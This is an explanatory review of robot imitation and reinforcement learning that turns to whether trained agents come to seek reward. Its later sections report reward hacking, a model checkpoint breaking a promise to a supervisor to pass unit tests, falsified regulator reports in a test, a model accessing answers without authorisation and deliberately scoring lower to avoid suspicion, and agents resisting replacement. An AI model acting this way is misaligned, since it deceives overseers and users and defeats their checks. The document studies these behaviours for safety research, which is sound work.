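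### Why robots act without looking

Random exploration won't work with so little practice, so most current systems start by imitating people who operate the robot remotely. A large network trained this way to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements is called a *vision-language-action model*.

These policies usually use action chunking, which means they commit to as much as a second of movement at a time, even though the robot can't react to anything during that time. The usual explanation for chunking is that errors compound, and a policy that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to drift away from its training data.

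Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that the main reason is the demonstrators' memory. Suppose a person always pauses for 20 steps at a drawer handle to make sure of the grip, then pulls. A policy that sees only the latest images can't tell how long it has been waiting. In its training data, 20 out of 21 such images lead to more waiting, so it learns to pull with a probability of 1/21 at each step. It has a 22% chance of pulling within the first five steps and a 5% chance of still waiting after 60. A policy that commits to a long sequence of actions can reproduce the whole pause.

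To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained policies that saw two images at a time on four simulated tasks. When people gave the demonstrations, the policies did best by carrying out action sequences of intermediate length before looking again. When the demonstrator was an automated policy that needed no memory, looking again after every step was best or nearly so. In a furniture assembly task, they then gave a scripted demonstrator some human habits, such as pauses of hidden length and repeated attempts to line up a table leg, and longer sequences became best again.

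They also tried to reduce compounding error in the furniture task by collecting more demonstrations and adding three rounds of corrections to the policy's own failures. If compounding error were the main reason to use long sequences, short ones should then have worked much better by comparison, but the best length barely changed once there were at least 200 demonstrations. With only 100, even the policy that copied the memoryless demonstrator did best with sequences of four steps.

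In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) give compounding error a larger role, but for a different reason than usual. They tested policies that chose a new action at every step, using an image from several steps earlier. On 90 simulated tasks, these delayed policies succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 89.2% for policies that committed to sequences of actions and 68.9% for policies that chose each action from the latest image. The benefit of committing to sequences therefore can't come from making fewer decisions. Lazzati and colleagues argue that the robot had drifted less when the older image was taken, so the policy is more likely to recognise it.

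Delay alone didn't always work as well as sequences. In a difficult tool-hanging task, it succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% for sequences. Choosing the delay at random at each step raised the success rate to 71.8%, which suggests that sequences also help by combining predictions made from different images.

The two teams disagree about how much the demonstrators' memory matters. Lazzati and colleagues found little relation between how much a task's demonstrators relied on memory and how much long sequences helped. But their 90 tasks had only 50 demonstrations each, and Zeng and colleagues also found that compounding error mattered when data were scarce. Compounding error is therefore part of the explanation, especially for small datasets, but it doesn't explain why policies trained on plenty of data still need long sequences to copy people.

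If missing memory is the problem, showing the policy more images should help. Zeng and colleagues tested this on two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag. When policies acted for only two steps at a time, increasing the number of images from two to eight raised success from 50% to 90% with the pills and from 60% to 85% with the paper, over 20 trials each. These were the best results on each task. Performance fell again with 12 images, probably because longer histories take more data to learn from.

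### Who decides whether the robot succeeded

Demonstrations don't provide a reward, so a robot that learns by practicing needs a separate source of reward. Often a person watches each episode and marks it as a success or a failure, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Sometimes a program can measure the result. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) rewarded a robot for laying a cloth over a frame, using a camera to track how well the two lined up.

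A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can grade tasks that are hard to measure. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained one to rate the result of a filmed episode from 1 to 5. Most public robot recordings show only successes, so they made examples of failure by cutting successful videos short or changing the instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, for example, shows a failure if the instruction was to clean the pot. On 2,831 test examples that people had checked, the model's average error was 0.67 points, compared with 0.91 for Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a more general model trained partly for robotics.

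They then used both models, and a person, to train a real robot arm by reinforcement learning. The arm started with a policy cloned from demonstrations and practised each task for 6,000 steps, or at least 86 episodes. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
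| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward was clearly a better grader than Gemini on the monkey task. The gap between RoboReward and the person is less certain, because 50% and 75% differ by only five trials out of 20. The person also scored only 0 or 1, while the models scored from 1 to 5.

A poor grader can slow learning or, worse, reward the wrong behaviour. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed as graders mainly because of reward hacking, in which robots found behaviour that looked like progress but didn't complete the task. The models missed brief events, misjudged objects that were partly out of view, and gave credit for getting close. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent assigned to assemble a nut collected high rewards from such a model without ever succeeding.

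Scoring a single moment accurately is harder than judging a whole episode. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) labelled images by their position in a successful recording, so an image from the middle counted as half done. After training, their model came within 0.2 of the label 50.6% of the time. If all 11 possible labels were equally common, always answering "half done" would come that close 45% of the time. Using the scores to weight examples in behaviour cloning still improved performance on all four real tasks they tried.

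*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in tests of 27 graders on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best graders' final scores were good enough to choose between finished attempts. Scores during an attempt depended more on how far along the attempt was than on what the robot had achieved, so they could keep rising after a robot had undone its work. No grader signalled when the outcome wasn't visible on camera.

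### Opening the wrong drawer

A robot can learn the wrong task even from a grader that usually separates success from failure. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a reward model called Robometer to train policies in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials per condition.

| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer further |
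|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | 18.3% | 10.8% |

In simulation, Robometer scored a random success higher than an attempt that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. Against a random failure of any kind, the success scored higher 85% of the time, but most failures were attempts that achieved very little. A developer who measured only the success rate would also think that Robometer had worked.

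With a penalty on drift, training weights each outcome by $e^{r/\lambda}$, which explains why both outcomes became more common. Suppose a policy opens the right drawer 17% of the time and the wrong one 14% of the time, both scoring 0.6, while the other 69% of attempts score 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, training raises the rate for the right drawer to 30% and the rate for the wrong one to 25%, because both replace attempts with low scores.

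Before training, Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict which of three arrangements of blocks would lead a robot to stack the wrong block. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they picked and didn't increase in the other two.

The table's last row shows their remedy. Before Robometer scored an attempt, the simulator redrew the images so that every object not mentioned in the instruction was back in its original place. With this change, opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Such images would be harder to produce outside a simulator.

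### Practising the last few millimetres

Xu and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence added reinforcement learning to a vision-language-action model trained on demonstrations. They collected one to ten hours of demonstrations for each of four tasks: driving in a screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in a charger, and plugging in an Ethernet cable. After adapting the large model to these demonstrations, they froze it and trained only a small actor and a small critic.

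The large model compresses what it has extracted from the images into a short list of numbers, the "RL token". It also proposes the next ten steps. The actor receives both and may change the proposal. Its training minimises

$$-Q(x, a) + \beta\, \lVert a - \tilde{a} \rVert^2$$

where $\tilde{a}$ is the proposed sequence, $a$ is the actor's version and $Q(x,a)$ is the critic's prediction of the return in situation $x$. The actor therefore departs from the proposal only when the critic expects this to pay off, and $\beta$ sets how much it has to gain.

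A human operator still decided when the small actor should take over from the large model, marked each episode as a success or failure, and could take the controls. Each task used between 15 minutes and five hours of robot data. Success on the difficult part of the screw task rose from 20% to 65%. The robot already did well at plugging in the charger and the Ethernet cable, but it became about three times as fast at the difficult part of those tasks.

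### When a person takes the controls

In DAgger's original form, control can pass between expert and policy at any step. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) explains that people find this hard because constant switching makes the machine oscillate. In *human-gated* intervention, the person decides when to take over and hand back control. This gives smoother corrections, but a long takeover can move the robot into situations that its own policy wouldn't reach.

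In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the operator took over when the robot was about to fail in a way it couldn't recover from. If the operator did nothing, no such failure seemed close, but the robot's action could still have been poor.

A person's correction is more informative if the record also includes what the robot was going to do. Xu and colleagues' method stores the person's action in place of the large model's proposal. Zhao and colleagues keep both and train a network to predict how a person would change a given proposal. The robot needs this prediction because it will have only the model's proposals once it works alone.

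Corrections are also more reliable for some movements than for others. When people corrected a robot arm that was plugging in a phone charger, their adjustments varied about three times as much at one joint as at another. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure how far the policy is from the predicted correction in units of each joint's typical variation:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{j=1}^{D} \frac{(a_j - \hat{a}_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}$$

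Here $a_j$ is one of the $D$ numbers that make up the robot's action, $\hat{a}_j$ is the predicted correction and $\sigma_j$ is its predicted spread. A difference of 0.1 between $a_j$ and $\hat{a}_j$ adds 4 to the sum where the spread is 0.05, but only 0.44 where it is 0.15. The policy is trained to choose actions with a high predicted return and to keep $\rho$ below a limit. It therefore follows people's corrections more closely where those corrections are more consistent.

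They compared this method, BEE, with their own version of the RL Token method and with DSRL, which steers a frozen model by choosing the random noise that the model turns into actions. Each method had 90 robot episodes for each of three real tasks and 45 for a simulated one. For BEE and RL Token, about 20 of these were corrections collected in advance. The table gives success rates over 60 trials per task.

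| Method | Plug in phone charger | Hang up snack packet | Align cloth | Place bowl (simulated) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 90.0% | 0% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 38.8% |
| DSRL | 93.3% | 13.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 42.1% |
| RL Token | 58.3% | 21.7% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 57.5% |
| BEE | 100% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 91.2% |

BEE's large lead was measured with very little data. RL Token reached 96.7% on the charger task with about three times as much. The charger and cloth results also cover only the final, precise part of each task. BEE still relied heavily on the operator, who controlled the robot for 30.5% of training steps on average and 65.3% in the cloth task.

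### What each kind of feedback adds

Demonstrations bring the robot close enough to success for practice to be useful. Zhao and colleagues tested two methods that used corrections and rewards but trained their policies from scratch. On the snack and bowl tasks, the operator had to control the robot more than 90% of the time, and neither method ever succeeded in the final tests. In Xu and colleagues' Ethernet task, performance fell most when they removed the term that kept the actor close to the demonstration-trained model.

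Unlike a verdict of "failure", corrections show the robot what to do where that model fails. But imitating them directly may not help. On the charger task, DAgger lowered the success rate from 90% to 63.3%. When Zhao and colleagues trained BEE's policy to copy the raw corrections, it did much worse at hanging up the snack packet, apparently because the corrections were too inconsistent to serve as exact targets.

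A reward lets the robot improve on what people showed it. Even a single reward for success can train it to work faster, because discounting makes an earlier success worth more. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step and 50 steps a second, a reward of 1 is worth 0.78 after five seconds and 0.47 after 15. In the Ethernet task, DAgger succeeded about as often as reinforcement learning but stayed much slower, since it was copying people. After reinforcement learning, half of the robot's insertions were faster than every human demonstration. If the plug didn't go in at first, the robot kept pressing and wiggled it, which none of the demonstrators had done.

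## Whether trained agents come to pursue the reward

A robot that practises with a reward for each plug it inserts gets better at inserting plugs. People often say that such a robot wants its reward, but this mixes up three claims:

- *Training selects for high reward.* Each update makes actions with better-than-expected results more likely.
- *The agent earns high reward.* Anyone can check this by running the agent and adding up its rewards.
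- *The agent chooses actions because it believes the grader rewards them.* This is *reward-seeking*, and it concerns the agent's reasons, not its results.

Training can select for reward and still produce an agent that earns little of it. Jueng's agent kept walking into the pit that gave a reward of 5, although reaching the goal would have earned it more. An agent can also earn a lot of reward without seeking it. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game, with a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When researchers moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran right. Running right had earned the reward throughout training, so nothing had taught the agent to look for the coin or to seek the reward itself.

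*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The paper doesn't count the boat that circled for points in CoastRunners, because it did not represent a grader. The definition covers graders in training, tests before release and monitors of models in use.

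### A robot, a can and a button

Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning does not in general produce agents that care mainly about reward. The essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one. A later note limits the argument to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO.

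In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. When the robot is rewarded, its network is presumably processing trash and cans, so the updates strengthen whatever led it from seeing trash to putting it away. Suppose the robot later learns that the button triggers changes to its network. Pressing the button itself would only make the robot more likely to press it again, and no past update has strengthened decisions aimed at that result. A clever robot that cares about clearing trash would also foresee that pressing the button could make it neglect trash. It might still want control of the button to prevent unwanted changes to itself, but Turner's colleague Quintin Pope calls that power-seeking, not reward-seeking.

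Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that come before it, but later corrected this because it isn't true of policy gradients in general. For example, a return below the baseline makes the preceding actions less likely. The corrected claim is that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. If a robot never presses a button in training, no update directly reinforces pressing it. But a network uses the same parameters in many situations, so other updates could still affect whether the robot presses the button.

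Turner argues that training for high reward need not eventually produce agents that want reward, because it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose the can is the only blue object in the training room, and the person presses the button each time trash lands in it.

| What the policy pursues | Reward per piece of trash in training | In a new room with a grey can, a blue box and a button within reach |
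|---|---|---|
| Trash in a can | 1 | Uses the can |
| Trash in something blue | 1 | Uses the box |
| Button presses | 1 | Presses the button |

All three policies earn the same reward in training, so selection can't favour one over another. Turner makes the same point about evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who mostly pursue other things. The tie removes one reason to expect reward-seeking, but it doesn't show that the robot will pursue trash in a can. What the robot pursues depends on which rule the network learns most easily. The policies also earn the same reward only if the grader is accurate. If the person sometimes presses the button when trash is merely out of sight, a policy that pursues button presses can earn more than one that always puts trash in the can.

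Theorems guarantee that some algorithms find a policy that maximizes reward. Value iteration, for example, stores a value estimate for every state and repeatedly passes value back from each state to those that lead to it. Turner imagines an enormous reward for taking drugs on the other side of the world. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1,000,000 that is 1,000 steps away is worth about 43 now, so the policy would travel to the drugs rather than take a single reward of 1 nearby.

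Value iteration can do this because it has a complete description of the world. An agent that learns from experience would have to try every action in every situation to get the same guarantee, and Turner notes that a real agent would soon destroy itself that way. Real agents explore much less, so they may never find the largest reward. If the robot hit the button by accident early in training, the reward would make it more likely to press the button again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do.

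Turner did not rule out reward-seeking entirely, and expected intelligent agents to care about reward as a secondary aim, as some people seem to. Turner also conceded that training on many kinds of task could strengthen thoughts about reward in all of them, while thoughts about trash would help in only one.

### Agents that track reward

Turner's argument doesn't cover agents that plan with explicit predictions of reward. One example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which is rewarded for winning and searches for the moves most likely to lead to a win. Its predictions cover only positions on the board, so its search can't include tampering with the program that records the result. An agent can therefore maximize predicted reward without being a danger to its grader.

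A policy gradient can also produce an agent that tracks reward, even if nobody designed it to. Suppose one of two levers usually gives a reward of 1, the other rarely does, and the levers occasionally swap reward rates. A simple network trained while the left lever is better learns to pull left, and it keeps pulling left if the levers swap after training stops.

Suppose REINFORCE trains a network with a memory through many swaps, and the network receives its past pulls and rewards as input. Even with its parameters frozen, this network can change levers after a run of failures. If the better lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, each failure quadruples the odds that the levers have swapped. A player that starts out 99% sure they haven't swapped should change levers after four failures in a row, when the odds are 256 to 99 in favour of a swap. REINFORCE has no model of the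 levers, but the network it trains can learn to behave as if it had one. This requires a policy that can observe its rewards and a training task in which responding to them earns more reward.

A different objection applies to language models, which are trained on text about tests, graders and reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner's own account suggests how reward-seeking could then grow. Suppose 2% of a model's attempts at some coding problems include reasoning about what the tests check, and these attempts succeed 60% of the time, while the others succeed 30% of the time. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.306 and the standard deviation is 0.461, so GRPO gives attempts with this reasoning an average advantage of +0.64 and the others −0.01. Training makes the reasoning more common, whether it led to better code or to a way of fooling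 the tests.

Turner's 2022 essay states that it did not analyse pretrained language models. In 2025, Turner withdrew an argument that reward-seeking was unlikely because agents wouldn't know about reward early enough in training. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a further reason to expect reward-seeking: it is a single, simple goal that works across all training tasks. But the essay argues that reward-seeking is far from certain and that several similar goals are about as likely.

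### Why hacking doesn't reveal a motive

Reward hacking by language models may suggest that trained agents come to pursue the reward, but it doesn't necessarily settle the question. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that models used to find hacks mostly by accident, while recent ones often reason about how they are evaluated and deliberately take actions their developers don't want.

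Turner replied in 2025 that the term "reward hacking" covers two things. One is finding an unintended way to pass, as when a model writes the expected answers to unit tests into its code. The other is pursuing the reward signal itself, as when a model overwrites its reward function to return the largest possible number. Nearly all known cases are of the first kind. When Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, into editing its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials by Turner's count.

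Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may not value reward. Turner points out that it could be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AI systems, or seeking reward as a means to something else. Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than it seemed in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. A model would disprove this prediction if it chose a higher reward signal over a completed task more than 70% of the time in varied settings and also tried to influence the signal itself.

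Under this definition, a model could cheat its users on every programming task and still not be a reward optimizer, as long as it left the reward signal alone. For those users, it may matter more whether the model does what the grader rewards when that differs from what the developer wants.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether trained models pursue the reward in a July 2026 study. When a grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a model that seeks reward and one that follows the developer behave identically. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured whether the models' behaviour changed.

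Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is an unreliable way to test whether a model pursues reward, because the model may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. GPT-5.5 recognised such a test and wrote code in the style that users preferred, perhaps because it thought the real grader wanted that. In another test, though, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, while a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

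The researchers instead fine-tuned models on invented articles, memos and academic papers that presented a false claim as fact. One claim was that OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with double quotation marks. Each claim had about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens. The documents described what someone preferred but never showed a model acting on that preference, so the fine-tuned models had no such behaviour to imitate.

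A single false belief wasn't enough to show whether a model was pursuing the reward, because a model that learns that the grader likes double quotes may assume that users like them too, and use them to please users. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

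The final method therefore sets the grader against another authority, such as users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a feature $f$ and the other authority prefers its opposite, $\neg f$. A second copy learns the reverse. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies use $f$:

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

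Here $R$ is the share of answers with the feature, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other authority. Suppose the first copy uses double quotes in 90% of its answers and the second in 20%. The gap is +70 percentage points, so the model follows the grader. If the two figures were reversed, it would follow the other authority. If both copies used double quotes in 60% of their answers, the gap would be zero, as it would be at any other shared rate.

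Differences in percentage points can be misleading near 0% and 100%, where rates have little room to change. When averaging across tests, the researchers therefore converted each rate $R$ to its log-odds, $\ln(R/(1-R))$, before subtracting.

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run that used reinforcement learning to improve o3's abilities, without safety training. They chose three features of Python style with no right answer: which of two ways to build a list, whether to use single or double quotes, and whether to handle errors or let the program fail. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of the three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions.

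On average across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whichever authority opposed the grader. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more willing to obey whoever the documents described. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and on a task that involved breaking a promise, but results were mixed on ordinary programming exercises and on coding tasks with a moral dilemma.

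### Honesty that depends on the grader

Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to write code with a restricted editing tool. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so it could finish the task only by breaking its promise.

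| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. Before reading any of the documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as the copy in the first column, as one would expect if it already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made the late checkpoint more honest than the early one, but this honesty depended on the grader.

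In one transcript, chosen by the researchers as an example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any lie as a failure. It then reasoned that unit tests would decide its score, made the promise and used the tool anyway. The late checkpoint was also much more sensitive to beliefs about the grader in a second test, where a model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

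### Tests on models with known aims

Højmark and colleagues tested the method by training three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always pointed to the authority that the version was trained to please. But on three other coding tests, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and training had moved this version towards users. Still, a small gap can point to the wrong authority, so changes in the gap are better evidence than its absolute size.

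A more independent test used two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the unit tests. For one style feature, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had separately noticed that gpt-oss-120b started hacking faster than Kimi K2.5 and did so more explicitly.

The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned to please graders in general, not just to use one trick. A model can hack without this tendency, for example by always marking difficult tests to be skipped.

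### Approval for its own sake

The experiment can't show whether a model values approval for its own sake. A *terminal* reward-seeker does, while an *instrumental* one seeks approval for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Both would have the same grader gap as long as approval served the instrumental one's purpose. They might behave very differently once a grader could no longer affect anything the instrumental one cared about.

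The experiment also did not test Turner's prediction. In the promise task, finishing the work was the way to get a high score from the grader, so the model never had to choose between the two. The late checkpoint can be a reward-seeker in Højmark and colleagues' sense without being a reward optimizer in Turner's.

Redwood Research describes an "honest test" that comes closer. Developers would truthfully offer a model full control of its own training in an isolated system and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. An agent that cared only about its current reward should accept. One with longer-term plans might refuse, because it would expect developers not to release a model that accepted. But a model may not believe the offer, and training it to pass such tests could teach it to distrust them.

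The evidence for growth in reward-seeking also comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Some documents may have been more convincing than others, which could bias a gap at any one checkpoint, but this can't easily explain the growth because every checkpoint read the same documents. Later checkpoints might have absorbed or recalled the documents better, but Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found none that adequately accounted for the growth.

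They fine-tuned only one copy for each combination of beliefs. When they repeated one combination five times with a smaller model, the results differed by at most six percentage points. However, any two of the five runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so the true variation could be larger. A gap near zero would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that it didn't absorb the documents. Future models may recognise the documents as fake.

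### Signs of grader awareness in other models

AI companies report related behaviour in *system cards*, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes significant rates of reasoning about being graded, some of it not put into words. This *grader awareness* increased during training and was lower in ordinary use. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with it, the model's reward in training fell and the way it communicated in coding tasks changed, so grader awareness had been affecting at least some of its behaviour.

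A monitor of internal activity in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

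An agent can be aware of a grader without seeking reward, just as a student can know about an exam and still study out of interest. An agent's written reasoning is also an incomplete guide to whether it seeks reward. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

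A model's answers about its motives may be unreliable because training may have shaped those answers too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, in interviews about its circumstances, Mythos 5.1 often said it might be answering positively only because of its training.

### If the grader were perfect

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task that can't be done. In four it admits this and gets a reward of 0, and in the other four it fakes a result that fools the grader and gets 1. GRPO gives the fakes an advantage of +1 and the honest attempts −1. If the model's reasoning about the grader led to the fakes, the update strengthens that reasoning too. Fixing the grader to detect fakes removes this pressure.

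Even a perfect grader gives good and bad reasons the same reward if both lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a model makes eight correct attempts at another task, four to help the user and four to please the grader. Every reward is 1 and every advantage is 0, so training changes nothing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, point out that the model could still misbehave where nobody grades it or where grades no longer affect it. A correct reward function therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has the intended goal.

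Punishing visible reward-seeking may not help either. If a model learns that graders dislike broken promises, it may keep its promises only when it expects a grader to check. Redwood Research warns that such training could also favour *influence-seekers*, which act to keep shaping how the model behaves after training. They would give up reward now to avoid being replaced, which would make them harder to detect. Redwood therefore recommends keeping some high-quality checks out of training, because if a model has trained on every check, developers have no independent way to catch it.

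*Inoculation prompting* is meant to prevent the problem earlier. During training, developers tell the model that a hack is acceptable, so that if it hacks, it doesn't learn to defy them. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still have undesirable effects.

An agent that seeks reward only for the current episode has little reason to try to influence what happens afterwards. But if one episode covers weeks of work, the agent has more time and more opportunities to gain control of the grader. When one copy of a model monitors another, it can help to reward the monitor separately for accurate reports. A reward-seeking monitor then has little reason to cover up for the other copy, at least while people can still recognise the misconduct it reports.

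Developers could also measure the grader gap throughout training. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise might reveal that the grader is rewarding something the model knows its developers don't want. They haven't yet shown that this would work as an early warning.
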